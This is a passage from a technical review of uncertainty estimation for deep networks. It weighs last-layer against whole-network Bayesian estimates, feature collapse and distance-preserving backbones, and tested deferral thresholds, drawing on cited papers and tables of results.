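Critics of last-layer estimates argue that the backbone can lose information the head would need. Separately, they argue that the estimate leaves out uncertainty about the backbone's weights.

Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) make the argument about lost information in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. They start from the need for self-driving cars and diagnostic systems to have a failsafe that passes novel or ambiguous inputs to an expert. A score that rises with distance from the training data could trigger this. Distances between raw pixels mean little for images, so the method has to measure distances between features, which works only if the backbone keeps the features of different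 inputs apart.

Ordinary training does not ensure that a network's features distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. A classifier trained to separate healthy from diseased eyes does not lower its training loss by also learning to distinguish a retina from an orange. Training a Gaussian-process head together with the backbone creates more direct pressure towards collapse, where different inputs have similar features. The training objective has one term for fit and another that penalises complexity, so once the fit is good, further training mainly reduces the penalty. As van Amersfoort and colleagues point out, the penalty falls as the feature vectors of different examples line up, so training pushes them together.

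Their remedy is to constrain the backbone so that, for any two inputs x and x′,

a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖

where a and b are positive constants. The lower limit keeps different inputs apart. The upper limit prevents a tiny change in the input from moving the features a long way. With a backbone that roughly satisfies both, van Amersfoort and colleagues are content to compute uncertainty in the output layer alone. What they distrust is a last-layer estimate on a backbone that nobody trained to preserve distances, and general-purpose backbones usually come without such a constraint.

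Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* that last-layer estimates understate epistemic uncertainty. The backbone's weights, like the head's, are learned from limited data. Other weights might have fitted that data about as well but produced different features, and so a different prediction for a new patient. A posterior over the head alone leaves out this variation. To restore some of it, they measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in the earlier weights, estimate how that response depends on the last-layer features, and rescale the features accordingly. The corrected variance is never lower than the original, and computing it for a new input takes about as much computation as before.

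The correction would not fix feature collapse. It depends only on the last-layer features, so two inputs with identical features would still get identical variances. A whole-network estimate could in principle distinguish them, because it also depends on computation in the earlier layers. Evidence that the variances are too small is therefore not evidence that the features have collapsed.

*Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) adds an objection to variational last layers themselves. Their Gaussian outputs cannot represent skewed or heavy-tailed uncertainty, and a classifier with such a layer can express uncertainty only around boundaries that are linear in the features. If this is right, these layers misjudge uncertainty where data are sparse, which is one of the places a deferral system most needs accurate estimates.

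### Plain confidence does about as well

Many papers propose an uncertainty score to catch a classifier's mistakes, but then test whether the score can tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object to this mismatch in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. Such a test penalises a score for accepting an unfamiliar image that the classifier gets right, and rewards it for accepting a familiar image that the classifier gets wrong. Whether an image counts as an outlier is also often a matter of opinion, for example when it shows a kind of ape that was missing from the training data.

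They want researchers to judge every score by how well it detects the classifier's errors, under many realistic kinds of shift, and to take the classifier's accuracy into account. Otherwise a method that makes the classifier worse can look good, because it adds mistakes that are easy to detect. When Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from several research fields this way, plain softmax confidence was best overall.

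Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, make a similar case for medicine. They expect most images in a clinic to resemble the training data, and every classifier makes some errors even on those. In their view, detecting novelty or improving calibration doesn't show that a score can find these errors. They tested several scores, including a last-layer Laplace approximation, and none consistently beat plain confidence. They weren't satisfied with confidence either, because every score still missed many errors. They claim only that the alternatives improve little on confidence, so a hospital should not take their result as assurance that confidence is safe.

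Ambiguity probably causes many errors on familiar images, which could explain this result. Confidence tends to be low in ambiguous cases, such as a lesion on the border between two grades. But if the lesion is of a common type, last-layer variance can be low even though the prediction is close to a coin toss, because the training data included many like it.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, extend the argument from finding errors to deciding what to do about them. They studied a frozen classifier that predicts whether a river is warm enough to harm salmon, and they assumed a far larger penalty for a missed warm day than for a false alarm. They argue that if a richer score is fitted to labelled errors, a fair comparison must recalibrate confidence on the same data. Otherwise, any gain may come from the labels rather than the extra signals.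 The richer score did not reliably reduce the penalty compared with confidence recalibrated in this way.

Yu and colleagues also argue that better error ranking may not lower the total cost, which depends on the kind of error and how often the system asks for a review. A score that can identify a river as unfamiliar may still not rank the days on that river by risk. They would still consider a richer score if it first lowered costs on calibration data.

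### Test the threshold and let the score be imperfect

Geifman and El-Yaniv assume nothing about how good the confidence score is. The user sets a tolerable error rate, and their method uses labelled cases to search for a confidence threshold. It also computes an upper bound on the error rate among accepted cases that holds with high probability. They chose this approach partly because it is often impractical to assign a penalty to each error and each deferral. They give the example of an autopilot, where it is hard to decide how heavily to penalize an unnecessary handover to the driver.

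Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turn the choice of threshold into a series of statistical tests. For each candidate threshold, the hospital starts from the hypothesis that the error rate is too high. It accepts the threshold only if the labelled cases contradict that hypothesis strongly enough, with an allowance for the number of thresholds tried. The resulting guarantee is

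P(true risk ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

where the user chooses both α and δ. Suppose many hospitals follow the procedure with α at 5 per cent and δ at 10 per cent, each with its own labelled sample. On average, at least nine in ten will end up either with a true error rate of at most 5 per cent or with no approved threshold. The risk need not be the plain error rate. A hospital worried about missed disease could control the rate of missed disease instead.

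This approach does not depend on how the network works inside. If engineers replace the backbone, they repeat the test. *Learn then Test* needs no retraining, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes risk control as holding "regardless of the quality of the initial model fit". A poor score therefore mostly wastes the doctor's time. If the score is nearly random and the classifier alone makes too many mistakes, the procedure will probably approve nothing and the doctor will see every photograph. Geifman and El-Yaniv warn that a badly skewed score can leave the bound far from the error rate the user asked for.

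The hospital does have to trust that its labelled cases and future ones are independent draws from the same population, because the proofs depend on this. A new camera or a new group of patients can break that assumption without anyone noticing.

### Which views fit together

The threshold can be tested whatever one thinks of the scores, since the procedure accepts any score. Geifman and El-Yaniv used plain confidence for their guaranteed thresholds because it had worked at least as well as a dropout-based score. But the guarantee does not cover inputs from a different population, the inputs that most concern van Amersfoort and colleagues.

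Wilson and colleagues' findings are also compatible with those of Bernhardt and colleagues, since a last-layer estimate may be as good as a whole-network one even if neither finds errors better than confidence does. Similarly, confidence can work well on familiar images even though feature collapse is a danger on unfamiliar ones. Mukhoti and colleagues already address both concerns by pairing feature density with the softmax output.

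The sharpest conflict is between Wilson and colleagues and Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, who published at the same conference in 2026. Part of their disagreement may not matter for deferral. If a hospital defers the 20% of photographs with the highest variance, the uncertainty that last-layer estimates miss changes which patients see a doctor only if it is proportionally larger for some photographs than for others, and by enough to change their ranking.

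### The questions that divide them

The disagreements are over seven questions. The first are about the inside of the network, the next about the data and the reviewer, and the last about language models.

1. Does it matter that the layers below are treated as certain? If whole-network estimates ranked cases better on the same trained networks, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues would have the stronger case. Ties across many realistic tasks would support Wilson and colleagues and help make up for the limits of their theory.

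2. Do the features still separate unfamiliar inputs? Finding unfamiliar images in the middle of the training data's features, in backbones that people now use, would count heavily against any last-layer estimate. If large modern backbones keep such images apart without special constraints, the worry about collapse loses much of its force.

3. Does epistemic uncertainty find errors better than plain confidence? A consistent gain over recalibrated confidence, measured on the classifier's own mistakes, would refute the sceptics. Success at spotting foreign images would not.

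4. Do the estimates hold up when the data change? A last-layer score that still ranked errors well at a new hospital, where confidence no longer did, would be the best argument for computing one. If both failed together, that would strengthen the case against the features and remove the main assumption behind tested thresholds.

5. Can a tested threshold make up for an imperfect score? It can if error rates stay within the promised limit while the system still answers a useful share of cases. Evidence against would be thresholds that defer nearly everyone, or an acceptable average that hides a high error rate in one group of patients.

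6. Which cases are worth sending to a human reviewer? If better error ranking reliably lowered total costs, including those of the reviewer's time and mistakes, Yu and colleagues would be wrong to doubt its value. Their position gains support wherever the improvement disappears once someone counts those costs.

7. Can a cheap probe decide when a language model needs closer oversight? A probe that passed most of the harmful cases to a stronger monitor, and few of the harmless ones, would show that the last layer can be enough for this purpose. Confident misses on new kinds of harmful text would point back to the layers below, or to a probe trained on too narrow a set of examples.

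## Does it matter that the layers below are treated as certain?

Treating the lower layers as certain apparently matters little for ranking a network's own mistakes. In most of the direct comparisons by Wilson and colleagues, the last layer's uncertainty alone separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the whole network's. But with the same prior, a last-layer estimate of the variance is never larger than the whole-network estimate and can be much smaller, so a system that compares it with a fixed threshold may defer too few cases.

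### Two kernels from one network

The linear approximation that Wilson and colleagues use for both estimates, around the trained weights θ̂, is

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ̂) + J(x)·(θ − θ̂)

J(x) is the gradient, which lists how strongly the output for input x responds to each weight. With a Gaussian prior on the weights, the linearized model is Bayesian linear regression with J(x) in place of the features. It is also a Gaussian process whose kernel is the dot product of the gradients at two inputs.

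For the head's weights, the gradient is simply the feature vector φ(x). If g(x) is the gradient for the backbone's weights, the two kernels are

last layer: k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′)

whole network: k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′) + g(x)·g(x′)

Theorists call the first the conjugate kernel and the second the neural tangent kernel. A last-layer estimate drops the term in g. With the same prior and noise, this can only lower the variance, because treating the backbone's weights as known means conditioning on them, which never raises the variance in a Gaussian model.

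### The theorem and its assumptions

Wilson and colleagues compare the kernels by their Bayes free energy, the negative log marginal likelihood, so lower is better. They use random matrix theory to derive its limit as the number of training examples and the width of every layer grow in fixed proportion.

The best possible free energy in their setting is (1 + ln 2π)/2, or about 1.42 per example. When the layers are very wide compared with the number of examples, both kernels reach it with a suitable prior. When examples far outnumber the width, only the whole-network kernel can reach it, and the last-layer kernel's free energy grows without limit as the assumed label noise goes to zero. This case is common in practice. For example, ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has 2,048 features. Its usual training set, ImageNet, has 1.28 million photographs, or about 626 per feature.

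Besides random weights, the theorem assumes labels that are Gaussian noise, unrelated to the inputs. The best value, 1.42, is the entropy of that noise. The last layer fails because 2,048 head weights cannot fit a million arbitrary labels, so its failure is less worrying than it sounds. The theorem is also weak support for last-layer estimates on a trained retinal classifier, because that classifier's features and labels are not random.

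Wilson and colleagues trained small networks and tracked the free energies of the last-layer and whole-network kernels during training. The last layer's free energy began much higher than the whole network's and ended lower, on synthetic data, two image collections and several regression tasks. The lower final value is weak evidence for the last layer, because it follows almost automatically from the formula. Free energy has one term for fit and one that penalises flexible kernels. Once the trained network fits its training data, the fit term is close to zero for both kernels. The penalty is always smaller for the last-layer kernel, because it is the whole-network kernel with a part removed. The experiment does show that training can remove the theorem's one bad case, but not that the remaining variance is right for new patients.

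### Ranking errors and ranking unfamiliar images

The experiments on trained networks are better evidence. To draw one sample from either posterior, Wilson and colleagues randomly perturb the trained weights. For classifiers, they then train the linearised model to reproduce the original network's outputs on the training images. They usually repeat this ten times, which gives models that agree on the training data but differ wherever the data do not constrain the weights.

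This procedure assumes no label noise, so with far more examples than features, the data should determine every last-layer weight and the variance should be zero everywhere. The variance is nonzero in practice because the training images' features hardly vary along many directions, and two or three passes of training barely move the weights along those directions. The resulting score mainly measures how far an input's features extend in them.

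The table gives AUROCs for four ResNet-50 classifiers, with the variance of the predicted class's probability as the score. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The "unfamiliar" columns show how well the score distinguishes correctly classified familiar images from images in another collection. Wilson and colleagues did not run ensembles on ImageNet because of the computation required.

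| Training data | Errors: whole network | Errors: last layer | Errors: ensemble | Unfamiliar: whole network | Unfamiliar: last layer | Unfamiliar: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| SVHN | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet | 0.81 | 0.81 | – | 0.80 | 0.77 | – |

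Wilson and colleagues describe deep ensembles as the strongest method overall. That is a fair summary for detecting unfamiliar images, especially when mutual information is the score. With that score, ensembles beat both linearised estimates on all three ResNet-50 tasks where ensembles were tested. For detecting errors, however, the last-layer estimate matched the ensemble on CIFAR-10 and beat it on CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

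Unfamiliar images also provide the best case for the whole-network estimate. With mutual information as the score, it had a higher AUROC than the last-layer estimate for detecting unfamiliar images on seven of the eight image tasks, which include four with smaller networks. For detecting errors, the last-layer estimate had the higher AUROC on five of the eight. Most of these gaps are small, and the image results include no measure of spread between runs, so seven out of eight is only weak evidence. But it is what one would expect if the backbone's gradients carry some information about novelty that the features have lost.

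The method used to compute a last-layer estimate can matter more than whether the other layers are also treated as uncertain. On CIFAR-100, a last-layer Laplace approximation detected errors with an AUROC of only 0.70, compared with 0.83 for the sampled last-layer estimate on the same network. With mutual information as the score, the gap shrank to 0.84 versus 0.86.

Wilson and colleagues also tested GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.842 for the whole network and 0.823 for the last layer. They found no statistical difference, but with five runs of each, the gap is about one and a half standard errors, so the last layer could still be worse by a few hundredths. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, with 124 million parameters.

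The savings in time and memory are much clearer. On GPT-2, the last-layer estimate took 0.26 hours instead of 2.55 and used 21 gigabytes of memory instead of 71. On CIFAR-10, it took 34 seconds, compared with seven and a half minutes for the whole-network estimate and nearly 48 hours for the ensemble.

### Adding the backbone's uncertainty back

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues want the whole-network variance without that computation. For each training example they calculate the features φ, which might be 50 numbers, and the backbone gradient g, which can be millions. They then look for a matrix A that predicts the second from the first:

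choose A to minimise Σ ‖gₙ − Aφₙ‖²

This projects the backbone's gradients onto the last-layer features. If the prediction is good, Aφ can stand in for g, and all the algebra collapses back to the size of the last layer. With a prior precision of 1 and G = (1/σ²) Σ φₙφₙᵀ for the information in the training data, the two variances are

standard: v = φᵀ (I + G)⁻¹ φ

enriched: v = φᵀ ((I + AᵀA)⁻¹ + G)⁻¹ φ

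The method changes only the prior covariance, from I to I + AᵀA. AᵀA cannot be negative in any direction, so the enriched prior is at least as wide as the standard one. With the same data, the posterior variance is therefore never smaller. In effect, the method is still a last-layer estimate, with a prior whose shape comes from the backbone.

The weak point is the matrix A. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues prove that its error shrinks with more examples, but their bound gets worse when the training features vary little in some direction. Wilson and colleagues found many such directions in trained networks, and these are where the prior most affects the variance. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues show that their networks' gradients concentrate in relatively few directions, but acknowledge that this alone does not guarantee that the last-layer features capture those directions.

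In the experiments, the enriched version consistently beat the standard one on the same trained backbone. On five regression tasks, it had a lower negative log-likelihood, which penalises a model for giving low probability to the true answer. On the concrete-strength data, for example, it fell from 3.39 to 3.10. On CIFAR-10, calibration error fell from 0.046 to 0.029, and AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images rose from 0.88 to 0.91 with SVHN as the unfamiliar set and from 0.62 to 0.65 with CIFAR-100. Estimating everything from 40 per cent of the training data made little difference on the regression tasks.

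The largest gain came in the Wheel Bandit, a task where too little variance directly causes bad decisions. A program repeatedly chooses among five actions, one of which gives a high reward, but only in a small range of situations. The program draws a plausible reward for each action from its posterior and picks the action with the highest, so if its variance is too small, it stops exploring before it finds those situations. In the hardest version, regret relative to random choice was 55.8 for the standard last layer and 21.8 for the enriched one.

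A variational last layer also treats the backbone as known, but it had a regret of 24.4 on the same task and did about as well as the enriched version on the easier tasks. A method can therefore ignore uncertainty in the lower layers without doing as poorly as the standard last layer did. The standard layer's variance was badly set for the task, and a better method of setting it removed most of the difference.

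### Too small everywhere, or wrong in places

A last-layer estimate can be too small and still rank inputs perfectly. This happens in a toy network with output f(x) = w·u·x, where u is the only backbone weight, w is the only head weight, and training has set both to 1. The last-layer feature is x, so the last-layer kernel gives a prior variance of x². Letting u vary as well adds another x². Before accounting for training data, the last-layer estimate is therefore half the whole-network estimate for every input, but both rank inputs by the size of x.

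A hospital can ignore this kind of mistake if it always defers the same share of its photographs. If it instead defers every photograph with a variance above 0.5, it will send fewer patients to the doctor. Resetting the threshold on labelled cases can fix that, but no threshold can correct an error in how the photographs are ranked.

Wilson and colleagues' settings suggest that their last-layer variances started out too small. In three toy problems, they widened the last layer's prior more than the whole network's, by a factor of ten in variance for a regression curve and of about five and seven for two classification problems. They chose these values to suit the problem or make the plots readable, so the factors are only a rough guide. In the nine regression tasks, they tuned each estimate's scale separately on validation data, and the last layer then had the lower negative log-likelihood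 on seven, mostly by small margins. By contrast, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues' theorem holds the starting prior and the noise fixed, so a last-layer variance that is too small in their comparison can be adequate after rescaling.

However, changing the scale of the prior can also change how inputs rank by uncertainty. In Wilson and colleagues' noise-free model, widening the prior multiplies every variance by the same factor, but with label noise the factor differs between inputs. In the earlier example with 99 training inputs at (1, 0), a prior variance of 1 gives a variance of 0.09 at (3, 0) and 0.04 at (0, 0.2). Raising the prior variance to 4 without changing the backbone gives 0.091 and 0.16, so the second input becomes the more uncertain one.

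This makes one of Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues' best results harder to interpret. They trained a network on red wines and tested whether its variance could distinguish white ones. AUROC rose from 0.88 with the standard last layer to 0.96 with the enriched one. Scaling every variance by the same factor would not change AUROC, so the enriched prior must have changed how the wines ranked. But a standard last layer with a wider prior might also have changed the ranking, and the variational last layer reached 0.95.

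The scale also affects the ranking if the system defers on the averaged probability instead of the variance. Suppose one photograph has a logit of 2 with variance 0.1, and another has a logit of 3 with variance 1. The probit formula gives them probabilities of 0.877 and 0.927, so the system sends the first to the doctor before the second. If the correct variances are ten times larger, the probabilities become 0.845 and 0.794, and the order should be reversed. A team that uses averaged probabilities therefore needs the right scale even if it defers a fixed share of cases.

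### Fine-tuned language models

The problem of scale is easy to see in language models. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a large model by keeping its original weight matrices fixed and adding a small correction, or adapter, to some of them. Each adapter is the product of two thin matrices, so developers train far fewer numbers.

In *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) used low-rank adapters to fine-tune Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on six sets of common-sense questions. They then applied a Laplace approximation either to all the adapters, which have about six million weights, or only to the adapter in the output layer. The second version covers even less than an ordinary last-layer estimate, because the rest of the output layer stays fixed.

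With the prior set from the training data alone, estimating uncertainty in only the output layer was clearly not enough. On WinoGrande-S, a small set of questions about ambiguous wording, the fine-tuned model had a calibration error of 31.2 per cent. The output-layer version reduced it to 22.8 per cent, and the all-adapter version reduced it to 2.1 per cent. On three of the other tasks, the output-layer version barely improved on plain fine-tuning.

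Yang and colleagues then held out a fifth of the training data as a validation set and used it to tune the prior, and most of the gap disappeared. The output-layer version now had the lower calibration error on three of the six tasks, although the all-adapter version still had slightly better negative log-likelihood on all six. The two rounds used different model checkpoints, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but the output-layer estimate's main problem seems to have been a badly chosen prior.

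Both versions estimate uncertainty after training has finished. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) instead learn a distribution over the adapters during fine-tuning. They argue that corrections made after training cannot prevent the overconfidence that fine-tuning creates. A small random matrix controls each half of an adapter, and training adjusts that matrix's distribution while fitting the model to the data. Each prediction averages the outputs from a few draws of these matrices.

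Their Laplace baselines cover the same layers as those of Yang and colleagues, and the figures match those Yang and colleagues published for the validation-tuned prior. The table gives calibration errors as percentages.

| Task | Plain fine-tuning | Temperature scaling | Laplace, output layer | Laplace, all adapters | Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande-S | 30.8 | 12.8 | 11.6 | 7.8 | 4.9 |
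| WinoGrande-M | 24.9 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 26.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.9 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 9.8 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| BoolQ | 7.4 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

Bayesian-LoRA had the lowest calibration error on the two WinoGrande sets, but the output-layer Laplace approximation had a lower error than Bayesian-LoRA on the other four tasks. Bayesian-LoRA had the better negative log-likelihood on those four and was more accurate than the output-layer approximation on all six. End-to-end training changes the answers as well as the uncertainty, so some of the likelihood gain may come from getting more questions right. Lin and colleagues also used label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than full certainty and can reduce overconfidence by itself.

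They also tested larger models, with up to 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Bayesian-LoRA had a lower calibration error there than the all-adapter Laplace approximation, at 5.8 against 7.1 per cent on a 14-billion-parameter model. They did not include an output-layer version in that test. Compared with plain fine-tuning, answering on WinoGrande-M took 1.9 times as long with the output-layer approximation, 2.8 times with four draws from Bayesian-LoRA and 4.4 times with the all-adapter approximation.

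Temperature scaling came close to the Bayesian methods on several tasks, but it doesn't change the order of deferral on two-choice questions. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues measured how well their scores rank right answers above wrong ones, and Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues tested ranking only on unfamiliar inputs. The evidence that uncertainty in the lower layers adds little for finding errors therefore comes mainly from Wilson and colleagues' image classifiers and one small language model. A fairer test of the enriched method would compare it with a plain last layer on the same trained networks, tune both priors on the same validation data, and score both on how well they detect the networks' mistakes.

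## Do the features still separate unfamiliar inputs?

Large frozen backbones usually separate a classifier's training images from images that look very different. They do much worse when the difference is subtle, such as a disease absent from the training data, and fine-tuning a backbone on one kind of image can undo some of the separation. The head cannot correct either problem because it receives only the features.

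### What training discards

In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) explain feature collapse with a toy problem that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both normally within a few units of zero. The label is the sign of x₁, apart from occasional noise, and does not depend on x₂. The best possible classifier ignores x₂, so training does not reward the backbone for preserving it. A backbone that has dropped x₂ gives the input (1, 1000) the same features as (1, 0), even though an x₂ of 1000 is about a thousand standard deviations from normal.

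Whether that is a fault depends on what x₂ measures. If it is a medical measurement, a doctor would want to know about a value of 1,000, but if it is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier should ignore it. The labels are the same in both cases, so the training data cannot show which differences the features should keep.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, apply similar reasoning to datasets from a single domain, such as X-rays, where knowing that an image is an X-ray does not help to name the disease. They prove that a backbone that keeps only what is needed to predict the label retains no information about the domain.

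Real networks compress less thoroughly, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and their measurements fit that. They report FPR@95, the false-positive rate at the threshold where a detector finds 95 per cent of its targets. A useless score gets 95 per cent and a perfect one gets zero. Networks trained on medical images got 53 per cent at telling those images from handwritten digits. That is very poor for such an easy distinction, but it does not indicate total collapse.

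### Why test accuracy does not reveal it

A test set normally comes from the same source as the training set, so it contains only familiar inputs. A backbone that gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones therefore loses no test accuracy.

In 2021, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two existing Gaussian-process head designs together with a backbone on CIFAR-10, then tested whether their uncertainty could distinguish CIFAR-10 images from the house numbers in SVHN. With an unconstrained backbone, one design classified 93.6 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but its AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.498, no better than chance. With a distance-preserving backbone, its accuracy was 95.7 per cent and its AUROC was 0.959.

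The constraint may not explain all of that gap. The unconstrained backbone was a VGG-19, an older network without residual connections (shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output), while the constrained one was a Wide ResNet, which has them. The head also mattered, because the second design still reached 0.876 on the VGG-19.

*Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty* (Franchi, Yu and colleagues, 2022) compares two networks trained on a toy dataset. Both reached about 99 per cent accuracy, but in a two-dimensional projection of the features, the two classes overlapped in one network and were well separated in the other. The accuracy figures did not reveal this difference, though a projection can hide separation in other directions.

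### Forcing the backbone to keep distances

The usual remedy is the pair of limits introduced earlier, which keep the distance between any two inputs' features between a and b times the distance between the inputs. A backbone that satisfies both is bi-Lipschitz. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1000) are 1,000 units apart, so with a = 0.1 their features must be at least 100 apart. The upper limit alone does not prevent collapse, since a network that gives every input the same features satisfies it.

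DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), the method that van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed in 2020, encourages this with a gradient penalty. It learns a centre e for each class c and measures how close an input's features are to it:

K_c = exp( −‖W_c φ(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²) )

W_c is a learned matrix, n is the length of the centre vector, and σ sets how quickly closeness falls with distance. An input that is far from every centre gets high uncertainty. The training loss then includes the term

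λ ( ‖∇ₓ Σ K_c‖² − 1 )²

which pushes the gradient of the summed closeness, taken with respect to the pixels, towards a length of 1. If the gradient were zero, the output would not respond to small changes in the image at all.

The summed closeness is a single number, so its gradient at each training image picks out only one direction among the 3,072 input dimensions of a 32 × 32 colour image. The penalty therefore leaves the network free to ignore changes in all the other directions. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge this and call their explanation of the penalty's success speculative.

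Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, took a different route for SNGP, the Gaussian-process head with random features. A residual block computes h(x) = x + g(x). Suppose that g never changes by more than α times the change in its input, with α below 1. Then

‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − α)‖x − x′‖

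so the block cannot merge two different inputs. To keep α small, the training program estimates the most that each weight matrix can stretch a vector, known as its spectral norm, and scales the matrix down if that exceeds a set limit. This is spectral normalisation. It takes much less computation than the gradient penalty, which raised the time for one pass through DUQ's training data from 27 to 103 seconds.

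The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. Over L blocks, distances can be multiplied by as little as (1 − α)^L or as much as (1 + α)^L. With α = 0.5 and ten blocks, the distance between two inputs can end up anywhere from about a thousandth to about 58 times its original value.

*Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2021) shows that there is no guarantee in practice. A function cannot be bi-Lipschitz if it maps to a space with fewer dimensions, as nearly all image classifiers do. For example, a Wide ResNet maps the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR image to 640 features, so around any image there are at least 2,432 independent directions in which a tiny step barely changes the features. Many such steps in a row can lead to a very different image with nearly the same features. Researchers also tend to set the limit on the spectral norm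 above 1 because that works better, but then the subtraction in the inequality no longer gives a positive number.

Smith and colleagues offer another explanation for why spectral normalisation helps anyway. These networks shrink an image in steps that amount to keeping every second pixel, which loses fine detail but preserves coarse structure. If two images differ mainly in coarse structure, a constrained block keeps that difference. The explanation requires this to hold at every stage of the network, which they could not prove. If they are right, the constraint should help with images that contain different shapes, but it is less certain to help with differences in fine texture, such as the noise of a new camera's sensor.

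### What the constrained networks achieved

DUQ's penalty raised its AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927 for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN, while accuracy fell from 94.2 to 93.2 per cent. Choosing between the two versions by accuracy would therefore have favoured the one that was worse at detecting SVHN images. But an ordinary softmax network reached an AUROC of 0.906, so most of the gain made up for a loss caused by DUQ's design. On a second pair of datasets, clothing and handwritten digits, the penalty made little difference. AUROC was 0.948 without it, 0.955 with a weak penalty and 0.932 with a strong one.

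In a more informative test of SNGP, Liu and colleagues trained networks with spectral normalisation alone, a Gaussian-process head alone, both, or neither. One task was to recognise requests that a chatbot with 150 services could not handle. AUROC was 0.897 for the plain network, 0.922 with spectral normalisation, 0.941 with the Gaussian-process head and 0.969 with both. When a CIFAR-100 classifier had to spot house numbers, neither change helped by itself, but the combination did. These results are good evidence that a distance-based head works better on constrained features.

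In 2021 van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), the constrained Gaussian-process model that reached about 0.96 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. They had noticed that, because SNGP's head is linear, a very large training set can shrink its variance even where there are no data. In a one-dimensional example with a gap in the data, SNGP's uncertainty in the gap was high after 1,000 training points and close to zero after a million. DUE summarises the training data with a few learned reference points, and its uncertainty in the gap stayed high. Ten reference points were enough for CIFAR-10, and the model ran only 3 per cent slower than a softmax network. They also extended the constraint to batch normalisation, a rescaling step that SNGP does not constrain and that could stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12.

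Mukhoti and colleagues then asked whether the special heads were needed. Their method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), keeps the spectral normalisation and an ordinary softmax head, and fits a Gaussian density to the features after training. They compared it with the other methods on CIFAR-10 classifiers, averaging over 25 runs. The table gives AUROCs for telling CIFAR-10 from three other datasets.

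| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, no constraint | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five, entropy | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU matched an ensemble with a single network, which is more impressive than its margins over plain softmax entropy. It beat softmax entropy by two hundredths on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10. DUQ did worse than softmax entropy on all three datasets, and SNGP did slightly worse on SVHN, although both had beaten the plain networks in their own papers.

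DUQ also proved hard to train. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) attributes failed attempts on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet to the gradient penalty. Getting DUQ to work required switching to spectral normalisation and choosing the settings carefully. DUQ and DDU are still used as baselines, and *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty, includes both.

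### Does the constraint deserve the credit?

All of these results concern detecting foreign images. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) tested whether the same scores separate right predictions from wrong ones as the data gradually change. They call this calibration, but they measured ranking. They used corrupted versions of CIFAR images and a simulated drive in which the sun sank and the rain grew heavier. In the driving task, the network labels every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The table shows AUROCs for detecting errors.

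| Score | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.854 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | did not train | did not train |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
| DDU, density only | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.467 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.863 |

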